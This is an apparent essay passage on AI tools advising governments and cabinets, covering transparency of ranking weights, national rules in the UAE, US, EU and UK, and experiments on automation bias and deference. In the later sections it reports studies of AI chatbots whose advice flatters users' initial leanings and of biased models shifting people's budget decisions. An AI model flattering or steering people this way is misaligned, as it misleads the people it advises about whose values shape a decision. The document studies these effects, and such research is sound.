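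In Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), Emirati members of a national programme for experts welcome the Cabinet AI Advisor and stress that it will support ministers without replacing them. One of them, Yasser Al Shehhi, expects it to trace how a transport policy affects the economy, the environment and society. Another, Sultan Al Raeesi, wants clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability as AI's role in policy grows. Such rules matter because a tool that finds effects in more areas, as in Al Shehhi's example, also has more effects to weigh against one another.

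### Tools for British officials

In July 2026 the UK Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, would attend cabinet and lead a new taskforce to promote the use of AI across the public sector. The AI tools are used below cabinet level, by the officials who prepare advice.

Policy Atlas is an AI tool that finds and summarizes evidence about policies from around the world. Nesta, a British innovation charity, built it and has tested it on live policy questions with 40 people in the health department and 10 in the Cabinet Office. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) also draws on interviews with current and former officials. Demand was strongest for help at the start of the process, when officials work out which options exist.

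People wanted two different things from it. A former deputy director at the Cabinet Office hoped foreign examples would make British policy less parochial, and a Treasury economist wanted "a long list of potential options". Both uses add options. Former advisers at 10 Downing Street wanted a quick check of what the balance of evidence suggested before they asked a department to work on an idea or wrote to the prime minister. That check can end an idea before any department has examined it.

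A research officer in the health department said that Policy Atlas had saved a great deal of time but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. Nesta concludes that the tool speeds up the search and leaves the judgement to people. This fits the officer's experience, but the evidence is comments from the developer's own pilot, which had no comparison group. The search also involves some judgement. Officials wanted a table showing each policy's design, strength of evidence, outcomes, costs, risks, practical requirements and suitability for Britain. These columns are criteria, and they would cover fairness between regions only if somebody treated it as an outcome.

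The usual way of making policy is a low standard for such tools to beat. Laura Gilbert, who has worked in the British government, writes in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) that she more than once saw "four blokes from the same school" invent a policy overnight in Downing Street, to be announced in the morning. Their criteria were no more visible than a language model's. She also describes the probation reform of 2014, which cost £3.7 billion and went ahead without a pilot, although probation staff had objected. A tool that showed ministers foreign evidence or the staff's objections might have helped.

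### How a shortlist sets the criteria

The housing plans show how much a shortlist can affect a decision. Suppose an official asks for options with strong evidence behind them, and the tool drops plan C because no country has tried it. The regions minister, whose weights gave plan C 72 points, can now choose only between plan B with 59 and plan A with 52, and may never learn that plan C existed. If the official instead rules out any plan that scores below 50 on savings, the tool drops plan B. The housing minister gave savings a weight of only 0.2, but she cannot restore plan B by changing her weights.

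A cutoff therefore works differently from a weight. An option gets no credit for savings above 50, and one that falls below 50 can't make up the shortfall by housing more people. Some cutoffs are sensible, such as one that excludes illegal plans. But the cutoff for savings is a value judgement, and the one for evidence can be too. There is more evidence on policies that governments have already tried and on effects that are easy to measure, so requiring strong evidence tends to favour familiar options.

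Screening also changes which criteria matter later. Once the US Department of Energy had screened its waste sites for safety and environmental harm, cost mattered more. If a tool filtered housing plans by price, the remaining plans would have similar prices, and the cabinet would argue about other criteria.

The choice of sources has a similar effect. The UAE's "approved set of inputs and sources" should keep out rumours and fabricated studies. But if the set contains many economic forecasts and few surveys of tenants, the advisers will produce much more analysis of growth than of living conditions. The government has not published the set or named the people who approve it.

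### Four ways to read 63 documents

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge tested how the choice of tool affects what officials learn from a pile of documents. In Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, they describe a study of 63 United Nations documents about AI, published between 2017 and 2024. They used thematic analysis, in which a reader attaches labels, called codes, to meaningful passages and then groups the codes into themes. They did this in four ways:

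| Method | Output | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The deepest reading, including unstated assumptions | Needs the most expert time |
| A customized ChatGPT followed written instructions, with experts developing the themes | 713 codes, grouped into 12 themes | Followed instructions inconsistently and needed checking throughout |
| A script sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, reduced to 9 | Needed people to decide how to merge the themes |
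| A statistical model looked for words that occur together | 14 rough topics | Gave no quotations to check |

People had a large influence on the script's result, although the script looks like the most automatic way to use a language model. It analysed each document separately, so it returned the same idea under several names. Turobov and Coyle wrote rules for merging the themes. In their words, "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". They also ran two further passes and checked the nine remaining themes against quotations.

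The same thing could happen when a housing ministry summarizes replies to a public consultation. If the merging rules put "homes outside the capital" under "economic growth", regional balance may never become a criterion, and plan C may lose its chance of being chosen even though no one argued against it.

Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods, because each gives a different mix of speed, cost, depth and human control. An official who needs to check claims can still rule out the statistical model, because it supplies no quotations. All four methods identified the same core subjects, including human rights, security and sustainable development, so the choice of method probably matters more for the finer themes than for the main subjects.

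Newer models will follow instructions better than the 2024 model in the test, but somebody will still have to decide which themes to merge. Turobov and Coyle recommend that a named senior official approve the method and that every analysis have a written protocol stating what the model should do and in what form. A minister could read the protocol before the ranking and ask why regional balance was missing. This seems the most practical proposal for making early choices visible, and it would take very little effort.

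### The UAE's new law

In December 2026 the UAE issued a decree-law on AI in federal entities. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that AI systems may analyse and recommend but may not exercise discretionary powers. Entities must assess their systems' risks and supervise the output, with closer supervision for riskier uses. They must also inform individuals if AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them.

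The duty to inform individuals would help a person whose benefit application failed. It would probably not apply to a cabinet choosing between national housing plans, because that choice does not decide any individual's case. Even where the duty applies, a person could learn that AI played a part without learning what weights it used. The ban on AI exercising discretion keeps the final decision with people, but an AI recommendation can settle most of a value conflict before they decide.

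The cabinet will write the detailed regulations, so it could require its AI adviser to show every minister the criteria and weights it uses. The UAE Government's *UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* would support this requirement, since it calls for a clear understanding of how AI systems work and make decisions.

### American rules on neutrality

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order's main example of these is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's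 output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued guidance requiring agencies to obtain from a vendor at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, user instructions, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask about the standing instructions the vendor gives the model, its content filters and bias test results. They should avoid demanding trade secrets such as "model weights".

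Those model weights are the billions of numbers inside a neural network, not the weights in a ranking. A minister who received them all would still not know how many people would have to be housed to offset a £10 million cost in the model's ranking. The guidance allows agencies to ask for test results, so a buyer could request an experiment that measures this tradeoff, but the standard disclosures would not include that measurement.

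The definition of neutrality also leaves out most of the problem. It covers judgements that developers build in on purpose, but a model's preference for one value over another, such as safety over autonomy, may be an accident of training. No model can rank the three housing plans without favouring some tradeoff between savings, people housed and regional balance, and a requirement to be nonpartisan does not specify which tradeoff to use. An official who enters her own weights complies with the order, because the user has asked for the judgement, but the order does not require her to disclose them to the people who receive the ranking.

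Still, the order usefully lets a developer include a value judgement if the user can readily see it, and the same rule makes sense for weights. To help a cabinet, the rule would also have to cover unintended judgements, and "the user" would have to include the ministers who read the ranking as well as the official who ran the model. Congress and the public would need a separate right to the information, because vendors disclose it to the agencies that buy from them.

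### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which it defines by a list of uses. The list includes assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits, helping judges to interpret facts and law, and influencing elections, but not advising ministers on policy. A tool that ranks national housing plans for a cabinet is therefore probably not high-risk, while one that decides which households qualify for housing assistance probably is. A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the duties if it only performs a preparatory task, poses no significant risk and does not profile individuals.

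This distinction is understandable, because an individual who loses a benefit needs protection, while a cabinet has experts, opponents and voters to correct it. But the plan a cabinet chooses can affect more households than any single eligibility decision, and outsiders can correct an AI's ranking only if they know it exists.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of this tendency, especially when a system makes recommendations for people to decide on. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or reverse it. They could hardly interpret a ranking correctly without knowing how much each criterion counted, so the article provides a good argument for showing the weights. But it does not explicitly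 require this, and a provider might try to comply with a warning notice and some training.

A high-risk system also needs instructions for the organization using it and an entry in an EU database, much of which the public can read. The entry briefly describes the system's inputs and how it works, which might reveal the criteria but not necessarily the weights. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list.

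### Britain's transparency records

The British government requires its departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The requirement is government policy rather than an act of Parliament. Each record begins with a short, plain summary, then describes the tool's owner, purpose, role in the decision, data and risks.

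This is more useful to outsiders than the American and European rules, because members of Parliament and journalists can read the records without asking. A tool that ranked options for a cabinet would seem to qualify, since it would significantly influence a public decision. A tool that only finds evidence is a harder case, because its department could argue that officials and ministers make the decision, although the tool may have determined which options they considered.

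A record also describes the tool in general, not each use of it. It might include a weight of 0.5 for savings if the department always used that weight, but not if an official chose it for one meeting. The members at that meeting wouldn't learn the weight from the record either, because the records were designed for the public and do not require officials to attach the weights to a cabinet paper. A department may also leave out information that it could withhold under freedom of information law, which includes some advice to ministers.

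### Should cabinet advice stay secret?

Governments have good reasons to keep advice to cabinets confidential. Ministers are supposed to argue freely in private and then defend the decision together. If a government published the weights in the housing example, everyone would know that the finance minister had preferred plan A, the housing minister plan B and the regions minister plan C. Two of the three would have to defend a plan that ranked lower on their own figures. Interest groups would also know which minister to press on which number, and a company bidding for the contract could work out how much the cabinet would pay.

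Requiring ministers to publish their weights could make the weights harder to see. A minister who expects a newspaper to report that she valued a home at £100,000 may refuse to give a figure, or ask a language model for a ranking without one. Danielson also suspects that politicians avoid explicit tradeoffs because of what they expose. If so, the weights would mostly be left implicit under such a rule.

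These arguments apply to outsiders and give no reason to hide the weights from ministers. A cabinet can keep its papers secret and still require every ranking to come with its criteria, its weights and a list of the options that somebody removed. The UAE's announcement stresses that matters before the cabinet are confidential, but this confidentiality is compatible with showing each minister how the Cabinet AI Advisor reached its recommendation.

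Much of what shapes a ranking is set before any minister speaks, including the tool's list of approved sources, its standard criteria, any default weights and its rules for merging themes. Publishing these settings would not reveal who said what in the room. It could still embarrass a government, and lobbyists would try to change the settings, as they already do with published rules on taxes or planning. Publication is worth these drawbacks because the settings may influence hundreds of decisions.

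Weights that ministers set for a single decision are more sensitive, but they need less protection once the decision is public. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 already makes a similar distinction. It allows the government to withhold communications between ministers and material about policy it is still forming, if the public interest favours secrecy. Once the government has decided, statistical information that informed the decision loses that protection. The predicted number of people housed by each plan would presumably count as statistical information. A weight probably would not, because it expresses a judgement, so the public could obtain the scores and still be unable to reproduce the ranking. To make that possible, a government could publish the weights the cabinet finally used, without the ones each minister had proposed.

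## Do officials and committees follow a machine's ranking?

The weights behind a ranking matter most if the people who receive it follow it. In the earlier cases, they often didn't. The US energy secretary recommended a site that had ranked last, Oregon's commissioners moved treatments within the ranking by hand, and staff placing donor lungs skipped patients at the top of the computer's list. In experiments, officials also usually override a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. People defer more readily when several AIs agree or when discussing a decision with a chatbot. Almost no one has tested what happens in an elected committee.

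### What counts as too much trust

People can ignore evidence against a machine's advice (automation bias) or follow the advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe (selective adherence). Reasonable reliance means trusting the advice as far as the machine's record justifies, and it can still lead to mistakes.

In a flight-simulator experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, relying on an automated aid improved students' performance overall but also caused errors. Eighty students watched a map and a set of gauges, and half of them had an aid that told them when to respond. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.2.

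Researchers can count such errors because they know what the gauges showed. A choice between housing plans has no comparable "ground truth" (König and Wenzelburger, 2020, *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*) because citizens legitimately disagree about what a good outcome is.

On a question of value, deference can mean adopting weights that one would reject if shown them. Suppose the regions minister would give regional balance a weight of 0.4, but receives a ranking that uses the finance minister's weights, which give it 0.1. Plan A comes first, so she votes for it. She has made no factual mistake, because every score is accurate, but she has acted on weights she doesn't share, and with her own weights plan A would have come last.

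To detect whether a minister has deferred to the tool, a researcher would ask for her weights before she saw the ranking, then show her the tool's weights after the vote and ask whether she stood by her choice. If she did because an argument had changed her mind, the tool had persuaded her. She could also follow the ranking without deferring to the tool if the cabinet had voted on the weights and she had lost. König and Wenzelburger argue that democracies rely on accepted procedures because people disagree about outcomes. Deference is hardest to detect when a minister has no settled weights until someone suggests some, because she then has no earlier view to compare with her vote.

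### Dutch school boards

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. They also made the scores conflict with the evaluations, so that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation.

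These are the shares of participants who followed the score and dismissed the teacher with the lowest one:

| Study | Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. They did not trust an algorithm more than consultants in any of the studies, and the civil servants trusted it significantly less. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias.

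The participants may not have judged well. The researchers had told everyone that the scores were 95 per cent accurate, which gave anyone who believed it a good reason to follow them. The experiments show that a machine's score did not override a written account of a person, which is encouraging for committees that receive both.

To test for selective adherence, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, El Amrani. These are the shares of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed her:

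| | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, all | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3, all | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

In study 2, participants were more willing to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan name. The overall difference is barely significant, and only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). Nearly all of it comes from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that this contrast between algorithm and consultants could be due to chance. Even so, the study is better evidence of prejudice in how people use advice than of a problem specific to machines.

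By contrast, the civil servants in study 3 were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to select claims for closer checks. Staff then reviewed the claims by hand, but the data protection authority ruled that both the algorithm's selection and the staff's investigations were discriminatory. Some families wrongly accused of fraud had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, weeks before the survey.

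A third of the civil servants brought up the scandal when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, distrust of the algorithm's score was weaker and no longer statistically significant (6.9 per cent followed it, against 8.8 per cent for the consultants'). This supports the explanation that the distrust came from the scandal. The reversal on surnames is harder to explain, because civil servants may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-owned organization. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this possible but less likely than a real reaction to the scandal.

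They also warn that deference could grow as officials get used to reliable systems, as seems to have happened in aviation and medicine. Their last experiment took place before language models became everyday advisers, so it may understate how much officials trust AI now.

### Officials who already agree

Evidence from working officials fits selective adherence better than automation bias. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers realistic scenarios in which a mock AI system recommended how to close off the area around a crime. The officers trusted and followed the advice when it matched their professional intuition, but not when the two conflicted.

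Judges in Kentucky show a similar pattern. After a 2011 reform required them to use risk scores when deciding on pretrial release, they released more defendants, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, summarizing Stevenson's study of the reform, report that judges overrode low risk scores more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

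Officials who judge a ranking by whether it matches their own preference can catch a faulty machine's errors, but a fair ranking is unlikely to change their minds. In a cabinet, a finance minister who favours plan A will probably accept a ranking that puts it first, while a housing minister who prefers another plan will probably question it. If everyone on a committee starts with the same preference, they may all fail to check a ranking that confirms it.

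### Pairs of people and panels of machines

In a flight simulator experiment reported in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), pairs followed an automated aid over their instruments as often as individuals did. Skitka's NASA report describes 48 students who worked alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.25 of them.

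A flight crew has seconds to react and doesn't debate what the flight is for, so the result is weak evidence of how a committee argues. But it does undermine the assumption that adding members is a safeguard in itself.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba tested the reverse arrangement, in which several AIs advise one person. They asked 260 people in Japan to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people would want a second date. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Three AIs improved accuracy on two of the three tasks compared with one, but five did not.

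Participants were far more likely to give way when all the AIs agreed. These are the results for panels of three when the panel's majority disagreed with a participant's first answer:

| Task | Switched to a correct panel: all agree | One AI dissents | Resisted a wrong panel: all agree | One AI dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
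| Second date | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three AIs were wrong about an income, participants kept only about a fifth of their correct answers. A single dissenter raised that to three-fifths but also made participants reject good advice more often. In these cases of disagreement, final accuracy was no higher with a dissenter than without one.

Some of this conformity was reasonable, because the panels were more accurate when they agreed. But the AIs had learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. The UAE's ministers may face a similar problem if many of their 32 specialized AI advisers recommend the same plan. If all the advisers run on one language model, their agreement may mostly reflect how that model implicitly weights the criteria.

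Predictions have right answers, and people may react differently when a question has none. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an earlier study of social issues in which people did not treat agreement among AIs as a sign that the AIs were right.

### Conversations about values

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an October 2026 paper by Conlon and Schwardmann, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had correct answers, such as calculating a tax bill, while others depended on values, such as how much prize money to take from a winner and give to a loser, or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10 per cent inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either decided at once or first chatted with an AI for up to four minutes.

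The AI's advice was flattering, in that about 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. It still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had not chatted with the AI. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected such advice to push these people further apart. The convergence was about the same for moral and non-moral decisions. An even more flattering version of the AI weakened the convergence but did not reverse it.

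Conlon and Schwardmann think people mostly learned from the conversation and discounted the flattery. Their data support this, because decisions converged more when the AI stated more facts and raised more opposing arguments. Such convergence is welcome on a question with a correct answer, and accuracy did improve.

Convergence is harder to interpret on a question of value. Two people who move closer on redistribution may have understood the problem better, or they may both have moved towards the AI's tradeoff. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, so they probably wouldn't notice if they had adopted that tradeoff. If every member of a council consulted the same chatbot before a meeting, they might disagree less than their voters do. This could make a decision easier, but some objections might never come up. Conlon and Schwardmann studied individuals, so they do not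 show how large this effect would be in a group.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) used a task closer to setting weights. Participants divided a public budget among four government entities that American liberals and conservatives tend to fund differently, discussed the split with a language model for 3 to 20 exchanges, and then divided the money again. Because the shares are numbers, researchers can measure exactly how far the advice moves them. According to the paper's title, biased models can influence such decisions. To identify deference, researchers would also have to tell participants about the model's bias afterwards and ask whether they still wanted the new split.

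### The missing experiments with politicians

No published experiment appears to have placed a sitting council, board or cabinet in front of a ranking from an AI and measured how its members voted. The nearest studies each lack part of this:

- Chiang and Li, in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups with individuals, but the task was to predict reoffending.
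- Salimzadeh and Gadiraju studied peers who decide together with AI help in *When in Doubt!*, and noted how little researchers understand about groups that work with AI.
- Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 American local officials for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, but asked about their attitudes to AI.
- Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes an experiment with 232 elected local policymakers, including mayors and school board officials, but it tested their response to policy evidence rather than to an AI.

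Results from students and paid online participants may not carry over to politicians. An elected member often has a public position to defend, which should make her harder to sway. But she may also have very little time, which would make a one-page ranking tempting. Clark (2025), in *Smart Support for Councillors*, writes that a councillor in a large New Zealand city may need to read 500 to 1,000 pages for each round of meetings, often in two or three days. Clark recommends piloting AI tools for councillors and evaluating how they affect the quality of decisions.

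The experiment with 232 policymakers shows that researchers can recruit elected officials, but a test of committees would need many more of them. Members of a committee influence each other, so each committee counts as one observation. The 232 officials would form only 46 committees of five. If half the committees saw a ranking based on one set of weights and half saw a ranking based on another, there would be 23 committees per version, enough to detect only a very large effect.

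### How a ranking could win without blind trust

Suppose a housing committee has seven members. Two prefer plan A, two prefer plan B and three prefer plan C. The tool uses the finance minister's weights and ranks plan A first. The chair proposes plan A and asks for objections. Two of plan C's supporters only slightly prefer it to plan A, so they vote for A rather than argue. Plan A passes by four votes to three, even though five members preferred another plan and nobody needed to believe that the tool was infallible.

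The evidence is strongest for the step where plan A's supporters accept the ranking without checking it, as the Dutch police officers did with advice they agreed with.

The evidence on the opening proposal is weaker. People often anchor on the first number or option they see, so their later judgements stay close to it. But in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), participants did not anchor on an algorithm's predictions of re-arrest. They assessed most cases in under ten seconds, which is very unlike a committee's discussion. A chair can also shape a meeting by starting with plan A, even if no member's private opinion changes. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI rankings.

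The need to justify dissent may matter more. Once plan A is the default, its opponents have to explain why the committee should depart from the analysis, and a part-time councillor may not have had time to prepare a case. Researchers have not measured this burden for AI rankings, but conformity in human groups is well known. In Asch's experiment, which Tsuchiya and Baba cite, everyone around the participant gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question, and participants went along with it in 37 per cent of the trials. If the first few committee members stay silent, the rest could therefore be less likely to object.

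Finally, if a plan fails, a member who voted for it can blame the tool if the tool ranked it first, but otherwise has to defend her own judgement. The lung board could likewise have blamed its experts for the fallback it adopted, because they had named it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy write in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that officials use algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions. Their own experiments were surveys about judges, so the effect of blame on committee votes remains untested.

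### Remedies

A common proposal is that people should form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all did this, and they still switched in 56 to 84 per cent of cases, depending on the task, when a panel of three unanimously disagreed with them. Judging first was therefore not enough to prevent frequent switching, though the experiment can't show whether it helped a little, because nobody saw the advice first. For a committee, the main benefit of judging first may be a record that lets members compare their votes with what they wanted beforehand.

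Explaining the advice has not helped much either. Explanations had no effect on the police officers' trust. In a pilot for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed wrong advice 62.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 62.5 per cent with one that described which features had influenced the advice. The figure was 70.9 per cent when the explanation predicted outcomes instead. An explanation can make bad advice more convincing, and this may also apply to the fluent reasons a language model adds to its ranking.

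Ordering students to check the machine also did little in the flight simulator. Students told they could verify the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told they must verify them followed 3.31, not a significant improvement. A "Verify" message beside each instruction did not help. Students taught about automation bias and the errors it causes followed only 2.59, but they missed just as many events that the aid had failed to announce. A committee with the same training might question a bad ranking more often and still not notice that plan C was missing from the list.

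Making people accountable for their decisions seems to work only if they feel accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots that they would be accountable for their performance in a simulator, but this did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots in any group who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Similarly, if every committee member had to give a reason for following the ranking, the result could be a stock sentence in the minutes.

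Putting contrary evidence next to the advice looks more promising. In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students imagined that a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. They were told how reliable each source was, and most chose the more reliable one, with no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people who followed wrong instructions in the simulator probably hadn't looked at the gauges, rather than having looked and disbelieved them. In the Dutch experiments too, the conflicting evaluation was on the same page as the score, and most people used it.

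A dissenting AI can also present contrary evidence, and it suits questions of value better than predictions. In Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, dissent led people to abandon some correct answers. That risk doesn't arise when a committee chooses between competing goods, because there is no correct answer, and a second ranking with different weights would remind members that the first depends on a choice of weights.

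None of these experiments tested a remedy for borrowed weights. The pilots and students could check the machine against their gauges. A committee that receives only a ranking of plans has nothing to check it against, so training its members to be sceptical will achieve little unless they can also compare the tool's weights with their own.

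## Should an adviser show value conflicts or settle them?

An adviser reporting on the three housing plans could tell the cabinet to choose plan C and give its reasons. Or it could explain that plan A wins if ministers care mainly about savings, plan B if they care mainly about how many people get a home, and plan C if regional balance matters enough to them. A recommendation settles the conflict between these goals before the meeting, whereas the explanation shows the conflict and leaves it to the ministers, who have to defend the decision in public.

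A recommendation has advantages. Ministers may have only ten minutes for the item, an adviser that has read every study may have noticed more than fits on a page, and the cabinet can still reject it. The debate over whether these advantages are enough is older than AI and comes mostly from people who study how scientists should advise governments.

### The case for showing

Experts often know better than voters what a plan will do, but they have no similar expertise in how much money the country should give up to house one more person. Voters can remove a minister whose tradeoffs they dislike, but not an adviser, and they usually can't find out which tradeoffs the adviser made.

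In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. compares advisers to people helping a visitor find dinner. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to one restaurant, while an "honest broker" hands over a guide to all of them. Pielke doesn't think every adviser must be a broker. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, so good information about its path is enough to decide what to do. Information doesn't settle disputes about abortion, because people disagree about goals. Pielke also accepts open advocacy, but he objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert presents a preference as if the science required it. A ranking with hidden weights has the same effect, even if nobody intended it. Pielke also thought that honest brokering usually takes a group of experts with different views, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single model.

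The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the work on cutting emissions for the United Nations climate panel's fifth assessment, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch went further in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). They reject the division of labour in which politicians set the goals and experts find the means, because the means have side effects that can give people reason to change the goals. For example, a climate target may look less attractive once people learn that it requires vast energy-crop plantations on land that now grows food. In their view, experts should therefore map several pathways, each with its goal, means, side effects and value assumptions, and redraw the map in response to public debate. This is more demanding than asking ministers for their weights once, since ministers may want to change the weights after seeing the results.

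In *Keep it complex* (2010), the policy researcher Andy Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, but results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who received only one of these studies would have thought the question much more settled than it was.

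### Values inside the facts

The case for showing value conflicts assumes that an adviser can supply the facts and leave the values to others. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we demand much more certainty that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

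Decision theory puts the argument in a formula. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, C₁ the harm of accepting it if it is false, and C₂ the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim does less expected harm when

p < C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

Suppose plan A relies on a cheap cladding and the adviser has to report whether it is safe in a fire. If approving dangerous cladding would be 99 times as bad as rejecting safe cladding, the adviser should call it safe only when the probability of danger is below 1 per cent. If it would be only four times as bad, the limit is 20 per cent. Two advisers who both put the probability at 5 per cent but used these different limits would give the cabinet opposite answers, and both answers would sound factual.

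Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report a probability of 5 per cent and let someone else decide. Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that to report 5 per cent is to accept the claim that the probability is 5 per cent, which again requires judging whether the evidence is strong enough. Rudner may be right in principle, but Jeffrey's reply removes most of the practical problem, because a minister who reads "5 per cent" can apply her own limit instead of relying on an adviser's judgement of what is "safe".

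Judgements about which question to ask are harder for an adviser to hand over to the decision body. *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* gives the example of British field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops. In the trials, growing GM oilseed rape and beet was worse for wildlife than growing conventional varieties, while growing GM maize was better. Some scientists objected that the fair comparison was with conventionally bred crops that also tolerate weedkiller. The right comparison depends on whether the concern is genetic modification or farming with weedkiller-tolerant crops, and no weight in a table represents that choice.

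Language models add values of their own. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) built a program in which several models debate a question and another judges the arguments. The user picks one of six ethical systems for the judge and decides how much ethics counts relative to logic. In their experiments, the judge's value system determined the overall direction of the debate. They warn that setting the weight on ethics to zero doesn't remove the values a model learned in training, and that no system based on a language model can guarantee neutral reasoning.

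An adviser can't show every value judgement or be perfectly neutral. But it can vary its assumptions and report the ones that change which plan ranks first, so a cabinet doesn't have to let it settle everything.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different objection in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often agree on what to do because they don't discuss why. Some want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, others because ecosystems might collapse, and others because a rare plant might contain a medicine. They can pass the same law, but they might pass nothing if they first had to agree on what a species is worth.

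The philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw this happen in the 1970s on the American commission that wrote rules for medical research on people. In *The Tyranny of Principles* (1981), he recalled that the members usually agreed on particular cases but gave incompatible reasons. An adviser that spells out every tradeoff could start an argument among people who already agree on a decision.

This is a good reason not to make ministers debate their principles, but a weaker reason to hide how a ranking depends on weights. The finance and regions ministers weight the criteria very differently, but both prefer plan C to plan B, by 63 points to 56 and 72 to 59 respectively. An adviser can point this out without asking either minister to defend a weight. If ministers accept plan C only because a tool ranked it first, they haven't reached the kind of agreement Sunstein wanted to protect.

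His argument also works better for yes-or-no decisions than for decisions about amounts. Supporters of the species law will have to revisit their reasons when they decide whether to spend £10 million or £100 million on it.

### Limited time and strong members

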